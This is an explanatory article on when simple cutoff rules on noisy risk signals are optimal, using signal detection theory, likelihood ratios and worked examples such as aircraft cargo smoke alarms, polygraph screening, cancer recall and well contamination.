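# Threshold rules on noisy risk estimates: when a simple cutoff fails and when it holds up

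## Risk signals, cutoffs and the two kinds of error

A threshold rule is a policy of acting whenever a measured sign of danger passes a preset value. Smoke alarms, flood warnings and some fishing limits work this way, as do the capability thresholds at which some AI developers commit to stronger safeguards. Every measurement contains some error, so a threshold rule will sometimes trigger action when nothing is wrong and sometimes miss a real danger. How much this matters depends on how large the error is, how common the danger is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A decision-maker who considers these factors might find a better policy than a simple cutoff, or might find that a well-placed cutoff is already the best one available.

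When a cockpit light warns of smoke in the cargo compartment below the cabin floor of an airliner at cruising altitude, the captain has to decide whether to go on or divert. Nobody can get into that compartment during the flight and, as FlightGlobal has noted, crews cannot verify fire-sensor readings from remote compartments. Blake (2000), in *Aircraft Cargo Compartment Smoke Detector Alarm Incidents on U.S.-Registered Aircraft, 1974-1999*, describes the typical flight-manual procedure: the crew shuts off the ventilation, discharges the fire suppressant and lands at the nearest suitable airport. At the time, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted cost estimates of $30,000 for diverting a narrow-body aircraft and $50,000 for a wide-body. Landing at an unfamiliar airport, perhaps with a shorter runway and a weaker fire service, also adds some danger. Flying on with a real fire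 could destroy the aircraft and kill everyone aboard.

Most of these warnings are false. Blake searched the US records and found 200 false alarms for every real smoke event over the five years before his study. The records for 1998 contain two real events, and in one of them the smoke came from the smoke detector. The 200-to-1 ratio is rough because he could not know what share of incidents reached the databases. Chin (2019), in *The Scalability of Smoke Detectors and the Viability of New Detection Methods in Aircraft*, gives a looser figure, stating that more than 90 percent of fire alarms are false.

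### Basic terms

The cargo alarm can illustrate all the terms that the analysis of threshold rules needs.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading (risk signal) | An observable number that tends to be higher when danger is higher | The density of particles in the air of the cargo compartment |
| Noise | Random error in the reading, measured by its standard deviation σ | Water vapour condenses near the sensor on one flight and not on the next |
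| Bias | A constant error in one direction | A badly calibrated sensor always reads two units too low |
| Cutoff | The value of the reading at which the decision-maker acts | The particle density that turns on the warning light |
| Threshold rule | The policy of acting whenever the reading passes the cutoff | Divert whenever the light comes on |
| False alarm (false positive) | Acting when there was no danger | The crew diverts and the ground staff find no trace of fire |
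| Miss (false negative) | Not acting when there was danger | A smouldering suitcase gives off too little smoke to turn on the light, and the flight continues |
| Base rate | The probability of danger before anyone sees the reading | The share of flights on which something in the cargo catches fire |
| Posterior | The probability of danger after combining the reading with the base rate by Bayes' rule | About 0.5 percent once the light is on, at Blake's ratio of 200 to 1 |
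| Optimal policy | The rule with the lowest expected cost among all rules that use the same information | The response to each particle density that costs least on average, counting both fires and diversions |
| Regret | The expected cost of a rule minus that of the optimal policy | The extra cost per flight of a detector with a badly placed cutoff |

A sensor can measure particles very precisely and still give a noisy reading of fire, because noise here includes responses to particles from other sources as well as electronic faults. The detectors in Blake's study respond to particles of any kind, and he counted an alarm as false whenever something other than a cargo fire caused it, even if the detector had worked as designed. Cleary and Donnelly, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, list condensed water vapour and other aerosols among the suspected causes of false alarms.

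Noise and bias call for different remedies. Averaging several independent readings reduces noise, whereas a constant error survives any amount of averaging. (Psychologists also use "bias" for a person's tendency to answer yes or no, which is a matter of where the person puts the cutoff. The word does not have that sense here.)

A fixed cutoff stays the same whatever the noise, while an adjusted cutoff is recomputed by the decision-maker for the noise, the base rate and the harm from each kind of error. Both should be compared with the optimal policy, which is defined as using the same information so that the comparison is fair. A captain with a camera in the cargo compartment would do better than one with only a smoke light, but this would show that cameras are useful, not whether the cutoff on the smoke reading was good.

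### A model with two states

The simplest useful model has two possible states, safe and dangerous, and one reading, x. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter by a vision scientist at New York University, sets out the standard version. In both states, x follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, but the mean is higher in the dangerous state. The units are arbitrary, so the safe mean can be set to 0 and the dangerous mean to 1. The decision-maker stops if x exceeds the cutoff c.

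Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The two error rates are then:

False-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c/σ)

Miss rate = Φ((c − 1)/σ)

The false alarm rate is the share of the safe distribution above the cutoff, and the miss rate is the share of the dangerous distribution below it. With σ = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the cutoff is one standard deviation above the safe mean and one below the dangerous mean, so both rates are 15.9 percent. Other cutoffs at the same noise give the following rates.

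| Cutoff c | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Hit rate (1 − miss rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 0.75 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Moving the cutoff lowers one error rate and raises the other. Bias in the sensor has the same effect. If the sensor always reads 0.2 too low, a cutoff of 0.5 works like one of 0.7. At σ = 0.5, this raises the miss rate from 15.9 to 27.4 percent and lowers the false-alarm rate to 8.1 percent, so someone who checked only false alarms would think the sensor had improved.

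The best cutoff depends on the base rate and the loss from each kind of error, as well as on the error rates. Suppose that danger is present in 10 percent of cases, that a false alarm carries a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 9, and that correct decisions carry none. Ignoring the reading and either always stopping or never stopping gives an average loss of 0.9 per decision. At σ = 0.5, a cutoff of 0.5 lowers the average loss to 0.286, the lowest that any rule can reach with this reading. A cutoff of 0.75 gives an average loss of 0.338, so its regret, the difference between the two, is 0.052 per decision.

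The model covers a single decision, and its result can reverse when the decision is repeated. In *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) studied a prey animal that must either forage or flee after an ambiguous sign of a predator. In the standard theory, more predators mean a lower cutoff, so the animal should flee more readily. Trimmer and colleagues then had the animal face the same choice repeatedly, with energy reserves that shrink each time it flees. As the probability of a predator rose from 5 to 20 percent, the best cutoff went up, because fleeing in a persistently dangerous place only postpones the risk while the animal gets hungrier.

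### The ROC curve

The rates in the table become a curve when one plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff. This is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. A very high cutoff gives no alarms at all and puts the rule in the bottom left corner of the plot, with no hits and no false alarms. As the cutoff falls, the rule moves up and to the right until it reaches the opposite corner, where it stops in every case. If F is the false-alarm rate and H the hit rate, the curve in the two-state model is

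H = Φ(1/σ + Φ⁻¹(F))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The cutoff has dropped out of the formula. Changing it moves the decision-maker along a curve, while only a change in σ produces a different curve. As Landy explains, this is the main attraction of the framework: it separates how well a reading distinguishes the two states from how readily someone acts on it. Two agencies with identical instruments can have very different records of false alarms simply because one is more cautious.

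An uninformative reading gives the diagonal, where the hit rate equals the false alarm rate. Better readings bend the curve toward the top left corner. The area under the curve summarizes this as the probability that a reading taken under danger exceeds one taken under safety. In the model this area is Φ(1/(σ√2)), which is 0.76 when σ is 1, 0.92 when σ is 0.5 and 0.998 when σ is 0.25.

### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

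Even for a test with an area under the ROC curve of 0.9, how likely an alarm is to be correct depends on the base rate, which the curve doesn't show. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the National Research Council, an advisory body to the US government, examined the use of lie detectors to screen staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories. It includes a worked example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an area under the curve of 0.90. That area corresponds to σ of about 0.55 in the two-state model.

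Suppose first that the agency sets the cutoff at roughly c = 0.54, low enough to catch 8 of the 10 spies. About 16 percent of the 9,990 loyal employees also fail, so the test flags 1,598 innocent people along with the 8 spies. Bayes' rule gives the same result in odds. Before the test, the odds that a given employee is a spy are 1 to 999. A spy is five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee (80 percent against 16), and this factor of five is the likelihood ratio of a failed test. Multiplying the two gives odds of 5 to 999 that an employee who fails is a spy, which is a probability of about 1 in 200, or half a percent. The figure for cargo smoke alarms is nearly the same by coincidence.

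Raising the cutoff to about 1.46 cuts the false alarms to 39, but it also lets 8 of the 10 spies keep their clearances. Even then, 39 of the 41 people who fail are innocent. For half the alarms to be real while the test still caught 80 percent of the spies, σ would have to fall from 0.55 to about 0.25. Actual polygraphs are further from that accuracy than the test in this example. The National Research Council found a median area under the ROC curve of 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory data, and thought laboratory results were likely to overstate accuracy in the field.

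A cutoff can be reasonable even when most of its alarms are false. If a diversion costs $50,000 and 200 out of 201 are unnecessary, diverting is still worthwhile on average if the one necessary diversion averts a loss of more than about $10 million, and the loss of an airliner full of passengers would exceed that. The Council judged both polygraph cutoffs unacceptable and advised agencies that insisted on screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Landy describes the same tension in airport baggage screening, where the rarity of bombs favours a high cutoff but the harm from missing one favours a low cutoff.

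### Origins of the framework and the appeal of cutoffs

Statisticians had named the two errors before engineers took up the problem. A false alarm corresponds to a Type I error, which is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and a miss corresponds to a Type II error, which is accepting one that is false. Doctors call a diagnostic test's hit rate its sensitivity, and one minus its false-alarm rate its specificity.

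Signal detection theory grew out of statistical decision theory and work on radar in the early 1950s. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) studied how an observer who receives a varying voltage for a set time should decide whether it is pure noise or a signal with noise added. They derived the best receiver for several practical cases. In the same year, the psychologists Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied the theory to human vision, treating the person as the receiver. Medicine and many other fields later adopted the ROC curve.

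Engineers and regulators have practical reasons to like cutoffs, whether or not they are optimal. A cutoff is simple to run because the detector only compares two numbers, and nobody in the cockpit has to estimate base rates or losses. Outsiders can also check it. According to Chin, a cargo detection system must detect a fire within one minute, while the fire is still too small to be a significant hazard. An inspector can time that with a smoke source and a stopwatch, although Chin adds that no standard test method exists. The requirement also leads designers to choose sensitive detectors, which helps explain the false alarms.

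The third advantage of a cutoff is that it fixes the decision before anyone is under pressure. A captain who knows that almost every cargo alarm is false has a strong reason to ignore the current one, but a captain whose cargo is on fire would have the same reason. Unaided judgement is also unreliable in these conditions. In the experiments that Landy reviews, people shift their cutoff in the right direction when one state becomes rarer or one error becomes more serious, but usually not far enough.

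Written procedures still leave crews some discretion. The crew decides which airport is the nearest suitable one, and Blake found reports of alarms from inaccessible compartments at cruising altitude with no mention of a diversion or a discharge of suppressant. Some of those reports may be incomplete, and he counted any unmentioned action as not taken. He also warned that so many false alarms could erode crews' confidence in the detectors and delay their response to a real fire.

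## When a cutoff is the best possible rule

In the two-state example with a base rate of 10 percent, a cutoff of 0.5 gave the lowest average loss of any possible rule. A proof of such a claim can't assume that the decision-maker uses a cutoff. It has to work out, for each possible reading, whether acting or not acting gives the lower average loss. The readings for which acting is better are often all those above a certain value, but not always.

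### The likelihood-ratio rule

Write p for the base rate, K for the cost of a false alarm and L for the cost of a miss. Both costs are net of what the correct decision would have cost, so for an airline K is the cost of diverting a safe flight minus the cost of letting it continue. Once the reading x is in, Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability of danger, q. Acting then costs (1 − q)K on average and not acting costs qL, so acting is cheaper when

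q > K/(K + L)

To turn this into a condition on the reading, let Λ(x) be the likelihood ratio: the probability density of x under danger divided by its density under safety. The posterior odds of danger equal the prior odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by Λ(x). Acting is therefore cheaper when

Λ(x) > (1 − p)K/(pL)

Here k denotes the right-hand side. A decision-maker who follows this rule takes the action with the lower expected loss at every reading, so no other rule based on the same reading can have a lower expected loss overall.

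When one error is much worse than the other, the cutoff on the posterior probability is far from one half. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) apply the rule to computer-security alerts, which an analyst can escalate or close. They assume that closing a real attack is ten times as bad as escalating a harmless alert, which puts the cutoff at 1/11, or 9.1 percent. As a safeguard for uncertain cases, they also escalate any alert with a 45 to 55 percent probability of being an attack. The safeguard never changes a decision, because the cutoff already accounts for uncertainty and those alerts are above it.

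The ratio can be far more extreme in medicine. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) reports that malpractice payments for a missed breast cancer average close to $1 million per litigated case, while a false positive costs about $1,200 in follow-up care. If every missed cancer led to such a payment, a provider that cared only about its own expenses should recall any patient whose probability of cancer exceeded about 0.12 percent. Not every missed cancer ends in litigation, so the cutoff should be higher, but counting the harm to the patient would lower it. A classifier tuned for accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, so it uses a cutoff of 50 percent. The paper minimizes the average loss in the worst cases instead of the expected cost, but its solution is still a cutoff on the classifier's score. In its mammography case study, tuning for accuracy made this loss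 77 percent higher in screening and 297 percent higher in diagnostic use.

One can also start from a cutoff and calculate how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify it. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) compares two cutoffs on the probability of breast cancer. With illustrative numbers, a cutoff of 5 percent catches 80 percent of cancers and raises a false alarm for 20 percent of healthy women. A cutoff of 2 percent catches 95 percent and raises a false alarm for 50 percent. The 5 percent cutoff is optimal if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the 2 percent cutoff is optimal if it is 49 times as bad. If these are the only two options, the break-even point between them depends on the base rate. When 5 percent of the women have cancer, the 2 percent cutoff is better if a miss is more than 38 times as bad as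 a false alarm.

The slope of the ROC curve at any cutoff equals the likelihood ratio there, so the best cutoff is where the slope is k. In a medical example from the US National Academies' *Appendix D*, 10 percent of the people screened have the disease, a false positive loses a person 0.05 years of life, and a miss loses them 0.5 years. The best slope is then (0.9 × 0.05)/(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9, and the cutoff at that point on the example's curve catches 80 percent of cases.

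### From likelihood ratios to cutoffs

The likelihood ratio is the right quantity to use even for someone who has no base rate and cannot quantify how bad each kind of error is. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) fixed the false-alarm rate and looked for the rule with the lowest miss rate. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, that rule is to act whenever Λ(x) exceeds a constant set to give the permitted false-alarm rate.

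The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with a rival rule that has the same false-alarm rate. Let A be the set of readings on which only the likelihood-ratio rule acts, and B the set on which only the rival acts. Since the false-alarm rates match, A and B are equally probable when there is no danger. Every reading in A has a likelihood ratio above the constant, and every reading in B has one at or below it. A is therefore at least as probable as B when there is danger, so the likelihood-ratio rule catches at least as many dangers as the rival.

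Neyman and Pearson thought the balance between false alarms and missed cases "must be left to the investigator". They compared it with an old problem about how many judges' votes a court should need to convict. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals. The values of p, K and L are one way to set the balance between the two errors.

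If Λ(x) never falls as x rises, every reading above the one where Λ(x) passes k also calls for action, so the likelihood-ratio rule becomes a cutoff on the reading itself. This property is called a monotone likelihood ratio, and it means that a higher reading is always at least as strong a sign of danger as a lower one. Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, proved that under this condition cutoff rules form an "essentially complete" class, which means that for any other rule, some cutoff does at least as well whatever the true state. Their examples include normal readings and also counts, such as the number of faulty parts in a sample of 20 (binomial) or the number of accidents in a month (Poisson). The result also covers dangers that vary by degree, provided that acting is better above some level of danger and worse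 below it. People who disagree about the base rate or the costs can therefore agree to use a cutoff and argue only about where to put it.

The condition demands more than a reading that tends to be higher under danger. Suppose that the noise follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a normal curve but produces wild values much more often, as a faulty sensor might. With the means of the two-state model replaced by central values of 0 and 1, and a scale of 0.5,

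Λ(x) = (x² + 0.25)/((x − 1)² + 0.25)

This ratio rises to 5.8 at a reading of about 1.2 and then falls towards 1. If k is 2, the best rule is to act on readings between 0.68 and 3.32 and ignore anything higher. A reading of 10 is almost certainly a glitch, and glitches of that size are nearly as common in the safe state as in the dangerous one.

### How noise moves the cutoff

The two-state model does have a monotone likelihood ratio. Dividing the two normal densities and taking logarithms gives

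ln Λ(x) = [x² − (x − 1)²]/(2σ²) = (x − 1/2)/σ²

Setting this equal to ln k and solving for x gives the adjusted cutoff:

c* = 1/2 + σ² ln[(1 − p)K/(pL)]

In the earlier example, p was 0.1, K was 1 and L was 9. These values are a special case because they make k exactly 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the best cutoff is 0.5 at any level of noise. The table keeps p and K the same and varies L and σ. The figures in brackets are the share of all cases in which the decision-maker acts.

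| σ | L = 3 | L = 9 | L = 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.57 (11%) | 0.50 (12%) | 0.43 (14%) |
| 0.5 | 0.77 (12%) | 0.50 (23%) | 0.23 (39%) |
| 1 | 1.60 (8%) | 0.50 (35%) | −0.60 (75%) |
| 2 | 4.89 (1%) | 0.50 (42%) | −3.89 (98%) |

With a precise reading, the loss from a miss barely affects the cutoff, because few readings fall between the two states. As the noise grows, the cutoff shifts to favour whichever action would be better given only the base rate and the losses. When L is 3, doing nothing is better without a reading, since its average loss is 0.3, compared with 0.9 for acting. The cutoff therefore rises until almost no reading can reach it. When L is 27, acting is better without a reading, so the cutoff falls until nearly every reading passes it. A cutoff that stays fixed while σ changes will usually be wrong, and the size of the resulting loss depends on how far k is from 1.

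The formula also shows how much worse one error must be than the other for a given cutoff to be optimal. In the polygraph example, the lower cutoff is optimal if clearing a spy is about 900 times as bad as failing a loyal employee, and the higher one is optimal if it is about 40 times as bad. An agency that finds both ratios implausible has a reason to look for another cutoff. If an agency cannot name any ratio, it has no basis for choosing between these two cutoffs.

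### When danger is a matter of degree

Many dangers are a matter of degree. Suppose a health authority tests wells for a contaminant and has to decide which ones to close. The true concentration, r, is normally distributed across wells with mean μ and variance τ². The test returns x, which is r plus normal noise with variance σ². The acceptable level is r*. The loss from leaving a well open is proportional to any excess of r over r*, and the loss from closing it is proportional to any shortfall, at the same rate per unit. The expected benefit of closing a well is therefore proportional to the expected value of r − r* given x, so the authority should close the well when its best estimate of r exceeds r*.

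Bayes' rule supplies the estimate. After the test, the density of r is proportional to

exp[−(r − μ)²/(2τ²) − (x − r)²/(2σ²)]

Completing the square in r turns this into a normal density with mean

μ + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)](x − μ)

The fraction in front of (x − μ) lies between 0 and 1, so the estimate falls between the reading and the average well. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and a noisier test means more of it. Requiring the estimate to exceed r* and solving for x gives the cutoff on the raw reading:

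x > r* + (σ²/τ²)(r* − μ)

With an acceptable level of 10 and a τ of 2, we can compare a clean district, where wells average 6, with a contaminated one, where they average 12.

| σ | Cutoff in the clean district (μ = 6) | Cutoff in the contaminated district (μ = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 |
| 3 | 19 | 5.5 |

At σ = 2, a reading of 13 in the clean district gives an estimate of 9.5, so the well should stay open. A true concentration of 13 would be extremely rare there, but many wells are at 8 or 9, and some of them will test too high. A reading of 9 in the contaminated district gives an estimate of 10.5, so the authority should close the well even though its reading meets the standard. More noise raises the cutoff when the typical case is acceptable and lowers it when the typical case is not, for the same reason as in the two-state model.

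This conflicts with the common intuition that a worse test always calls for more caution. That intuition depends on too little action being worse than too much, which linear losses with equal rates rule out. Suppose each unit of excess contamination causes 13 times as much loss as each unit of needless caution. The authority should then close a well if the estimate is above r* or less than one posterior standard deviation below it, where that standard deviation is στ/√(σ² + τ²). In the clean district, the cutoff is now 9.7 at σ = 0.5, 9.9 at σ = 1, 11.2 at σ = 2 and 13.6 at σ = 3. A little noise lowers the cutoff because the safety margin starts out proportional to σ, but a lot of noise raises it because the correction for shrinkage is proportional to σ² and eventually exceeds the margin.

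An authority that uses tests of different quality cannot apply one cutoff to all the raw readings, because a higher reading from a noisier test can give a lower estimate. In the clean district, again with equal loss rates, a reading of 13 from a test with σ = 1 gives an estimate of 11.6, which is high enough to close the well. A reading of 13.5 from a test with σ = 2 gives an estimate of only 9.75, so the well can stay open. A fixed cutoff still works if the authority applies it to the estimate, since the best cutoff is then 10 for every test.

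### Readings that need two cutoffs

A single cutoff also fails when danger changes the spread of the readings. In a pipeline, a blockage upstream of the gauge lowers the pressure and one downstream raises it. Let x be the deviation from normal pressure. Suppose that x has a mean of 0 in both states, with a standard deviation of 0.5 under safety and 1 under danger. The likelihood ratio is then

Λ(x) = 0.5 exp(1.5x²)

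This is lowest at 0 and rises in both directions. With k = 1, the operator should act when x is above 0.68 or below −0.68. With the earlier values (K = 1, L = 9 and a base rate of 10 percent), this rule has an average loss of 0.61 per decision, compared with 0.90 for someone who ignores the gauge. The best single cutoff only reduces the loss to 0.75, because it misses all the dangers on one side.

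If danger raises the average reading as well as the spread, the lower cutoff matters much less. With a mean of 1 under danger and everything else the same, the best rule is to act when the reading is above 0.62 or below −1.29. Dropping the lower cutoff increases the average loss only from 0.408 to 0.414, since readings below −1.29 are rare in both states. A single cutoff is not the best rule in this case, but an operator might reasonably accept the extra loss for simplicity.

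Neyman and Pearson worked out the general case for normal readings. If the mean and standard deviation are m₀ and σ₀ under safety and m₁ and σ₁ under danger, and danger widens the spread, the best rule acts outside an interval centred on

(m₀σ₁² − m₁σ₀²)/(σ₁² − σ₀²)

If danger narrows the spread of the signal, the best rule is instead to act when the signal falls inside the interval. An unusually steady signal can then indicate danger, as when a sensor has frozen.

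Changing the quantity being measured can turn rules of this kind back into single cutoffs. The pipeline operator can square the deviation from normal pressure and act when the result exceeds 0.46. In general, one can set a cutoff on the likelihood ratio, and a cutoff on any reading that rises with it works equally well.

A test based on the wrong quantity performs worse, even when the cutoff is right for that quantity. Neyman and Pearson considered using five measurements to test whether the spread of a process with a known mean had increased. The best quantity for this is the mean squared distance from the known mean, but they suspected that statisticians often used the variance around the sample's own average. With both tests set to give false alarms 1 percent of the time, the test using the sample average missed a doubling of the true standard deviation in 49 percent of cases, and the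 best test missed it in 42 percent. When the standard deviation had tripled, the figures were 17 and 11 percent.

### Deferring the decision

Besides acting or not acting, a decision-maker can often pass the case to someone who can examine it more closely. Chow analysed this "reject option" in 1957 and 1970. In modern terms, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) put it in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, a classifier should abstain when the expected loss from its best guess exceeds the loss from abstaining.

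If deferring has a total cost of R, the decision-maker should defer when both qL and (1 − q)K exceed R. This gives two cutoffs on the posterior:

R/L < q < 1 − R/K

The best choice is to do nothing below this range and to act above it. The range vanishes if R is at least KL/(K + L), because the loss from deferring is then at least as large as the expected loss from the best guess, even in the most doubtful case. Take the two-state model with K = 1, L = 9, a base rate of 10 percent and σ = 0.5, and suppose that a closer look always finds the truth but adds a loss of 0.3. The decision-maker should take a closer look when the posterior is between 3.3 and 70 percent, which corresponds to readings between 0.21 and 1.26. This option lowers the average loss from 0.286 to 0.165. Waiting for another reading is also a form of deferral, although the loss from waiting depends on what could happen in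 the meantime.

Chow's rule relies on the true posterior, and a classifier's own measure of confidence may be a poor substitute. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) gives an example in which a classifier can only compare a single reading x with some value θ. The cases that need deferring are those where x is below a second value, η, which is itself below θ. A natural measure of the classifier's confidence is the distance between x and θ, and by that measure it appears more confident about these cases than about any others below θ. A rule that defers every case within a certain distance of θ could therefore catch some of them only by also deferring all the cases between η and θ, which need no deferral. Cortes and colleagues instead train a separate function, alongside the classifier, to decide when to defer.

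A separate function still needs information that distinguishes the two kinds of case. *Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026) models a narrow specialist that should handle routine tasks itself and escalate those on which a mistake would be fatal. The best rule again compares the likelihood ratio with a constant, and Qian argues that a system must be able to change this constant as the stakes rise. But suppose the detector receives only a simplified description of each task, and that in some group of tasks each description is equally common among the safe tasks and among the fatal ones. The likelihood ratio for those descriptions is then 1, so any rule based on them, whatever its cutoff or complexity, handles the same share of the group's fatal tasks as of its safe ones. If it handles 30 percent of the safe tasks without escalating them, it also handles 30 percent of the fatal ones.

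## How much a fixed cutoff loses as noise grows

When a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm and 10 percent of cases are dangerous, a cutoff of 0.5 is optimal at every level of noise. Few real decisions are so evenly balanced. If a miss is instead 100 times as bad and the base rate is still 10 percent, the likelihood ratio at which stopping becomes worthwhile falls from 1 to 0.09, and the best cutoff depends on the noise level σ.

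A rule that stops whenever the reading exceeds c has an average cost per decision of

0.9 × [1 − Φ(c/σ)] + 10 × Φ((c − 1)/σ)

The first term covers false alarms, each with a loss of 1, which can occur in the 90 percent of cases that are safe. The second covers misses, each with a loss of 100, which can occur in the other 10 percent. At the fixed cutoff of 0.5 the two error rates are equal, so the expression simplifies to 10.9 × Φ(−0.5/σ). The formula derived earlier gives an adjusted cutoff of 0.5 − 2.41σ².

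| σ | Adjusted cutoff | Cost with the fixed cutoff (0.5) | Cost with the adjusted cutoff | Regret of the fixed cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 1.73 | 0.66 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −1.91 | 3.36 | 0.89 | 2.47 |
| 2 | −9.13 | 4.37 | 0.90 | 3.47 |

The second column shows the adjusted cutoff. The next two show the average loss per decision with each cutoff, and the last shows the difference between those losses. For comparison, the average loss is 0.90 for always stopping, because every safe case becomes a false alarm, and 10 for never stopping.

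With very little noise, either cutoff works because hardly any readings fall on the wrong side of either. At σ = 0.25, the fixed cutoff loses twice as much as the adjusted one, but both lose far less than always stopping. At σ = 1, the fixed cutoff loses almost four times as much as always stopping. Misses account for 92 percent of the fixed cutoff's loss at every noise level.

The adjusted cutoff never does worse than always stopping, because always stopping amounts to using an extremely low cutoff, and the adjusted cutoff is the best of all possible cutoffs. But its advantage shrinks almost to nothing as noise grows. At σ = 1 it stops in 97 percent of cases and reduces the loss by less than 0.01 per decision. At σ = 2 it lets only about two cases in a million go ahead.

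Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, compare this kind of adjustment to walking barefoot through a cluttered room. Dimming the light doesn't change how many obstacles there are or how much it hurts to step on one, but people slow down because they can no longer tell obstacles from clear floor.

A fixed cutoff loses more as noise grows even when the noise isn't normally distributed. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, prove a similar result for cases that vary by degree. They place the cutoff at the true value that separates cases worth selecting from the rest, and multiply every measurement error by the same growing factor. An error that puts a case on the wrong side of the cutoff still does so when it gets larger, so more noise adds mistakes without removing any.

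That argument applies only to a cutoff that would be right without noise. A cutoff chosen for a noisy sensor can produce a larger loss when the sensor improves. The cutoff of −0.10 is optimal at σ = 0.5, where its loss is 0.66. At σ = 0.1 its loss is 0.76, because 85 percent of safe readings are above it. An agency that buys a better sensor also has to move the cutoff.

### The break-even noise level

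The fixed cutoff does worse than always stopping when 10.9 × Φ(−0.5/σ) exceeds 0.90. This happens once σ passes about 0.36, where each error rate, Φ(−0.5/σ), is 8.3 percent.

The two rules differ only when the reading is below 0.5, where the fixed cutoff lets the case go ahead. Going ahead is worthwhile if the posterior probability of danger is below 1/101, or about 1 percent. Given only that the reading is below 0.5, this probability is 0.26 percent at σ = 0.25, which is low enough. At σ = 0.5 it is 2.1 percent, so stopping would have a lower expected loss even though the reading is below the cutoff.

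In *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support*, a paper on inspecting engineering structures, Bismut and Straub (2021) define the value of a test as the expected cost of the best decision without it minus the expected cost of making the best decision after each result. A test has no value if none of its results would change the decision. Above σ = 0.36, a warning light with a cutoff of 0.5 has no value, because the decision-maker should stop whether it is on or off. At σ = 0.36, someone who can see the number behind the light can use the adjusted cutoff instead, which reduces the cost from 0.90 to 0.39.

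The worse a miss is, the more precise the risk estimate must be for a fixed cutoff to beat always stopping. If a miss counts as a loss of 27, the fixed cutoff is better until σ reaches 0.74. If the loss is 1,000, it is better only until σ reaches 0.21.

A similar failure occurs in medicine. According to *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, a model that systematically underestimates patients' risk can do worse than treating everyone if the probability that justifies treatment is below the share of patients who have the disease. When that probability is above the share, a model that overestimates risk can do worse than treating nobody. Neither result is certain in any one sample, because chance also affects how many patients have the disease.

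Using a fixed cutoff of 0.5 amounts to underestimating the risk. At a reading of 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the posterior probability equals the base rate of 10 percent. The decision-maker lets such a case go ahead even though its risk is ten times the acceptable level.

### Avoidable and unavoidable loss

At σ = 0.5, the fixed cutoff loses 1.73. Moving the cutoff would eliminate 1.07 of this loss. The other 0.66 is unavoidable with this reading, because the noise makes the remaining dangerous cases indistinguishable from safe ones. Only better information, such as a more precise sensor or more readings, can reduce this part of the loss.

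The unavoidable loss can't exceed 0.90, the loss from always stopping, and it is almost that high by σ = 1. The avoidable loss keeps growing as noise increases. With extreme noise, the fixed cutoff is no better than tossing a coin, which gives a loss of 5.45, so the avoidable loss approaches 5.45 − 0.90 = 4.55.

The value of a noisy reading also depends on the costs. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, explains that a forecast has the greatest value, relative to a perfect one, for a user whose cost of taking precautions, divided by the loss they would prevent, equals the long-run frequency of the event. Always taking precautions and never taking them cost that user the same, so there is no good default. The same is true in the two-state model when a miss costs 9, and a reading with σ = 0.5 then removes 68 percent of the cost of the best decision made without it. When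 a miss costs 100, always stopping is already a fairly good policy, and the same reading removes only 27 percent.

Bismut and Straub work through an example using a real test, in which inspectors check for corrosion of the steel inside concrete by measuring an electric potential at the surface. A more negative value suggests corrosion. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.08 volts, and the mean readings with and without corrosion are 0.147 volts apart, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.54 in the two-state model. They assume that 5 percent of structures are corroded, that a repair costs €5 million and that leaving corrosion in place costs €50 million.

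| Policy | Expected cost (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Do nothing, without testing | 2.5 |
| Repair if the potential is below −0.31 volts (optimal) | 1.4 |
| Repair if it is below −0.28 volts (midpoint) | 1.5 |
| Repair if it is below −0.2515 volts (from an earlier publication) | 1.9 |

The midpoint does well because the critical likelihood ratio, 2.1, is not far from 1. The previously published cutoff catches 90 percent of corroded structures but would lead to the repair of 29 percent of sound ones. It loses more than 40 percent of the value that the test could provide. Changing the cutoff would avoid this loss without new equipment.

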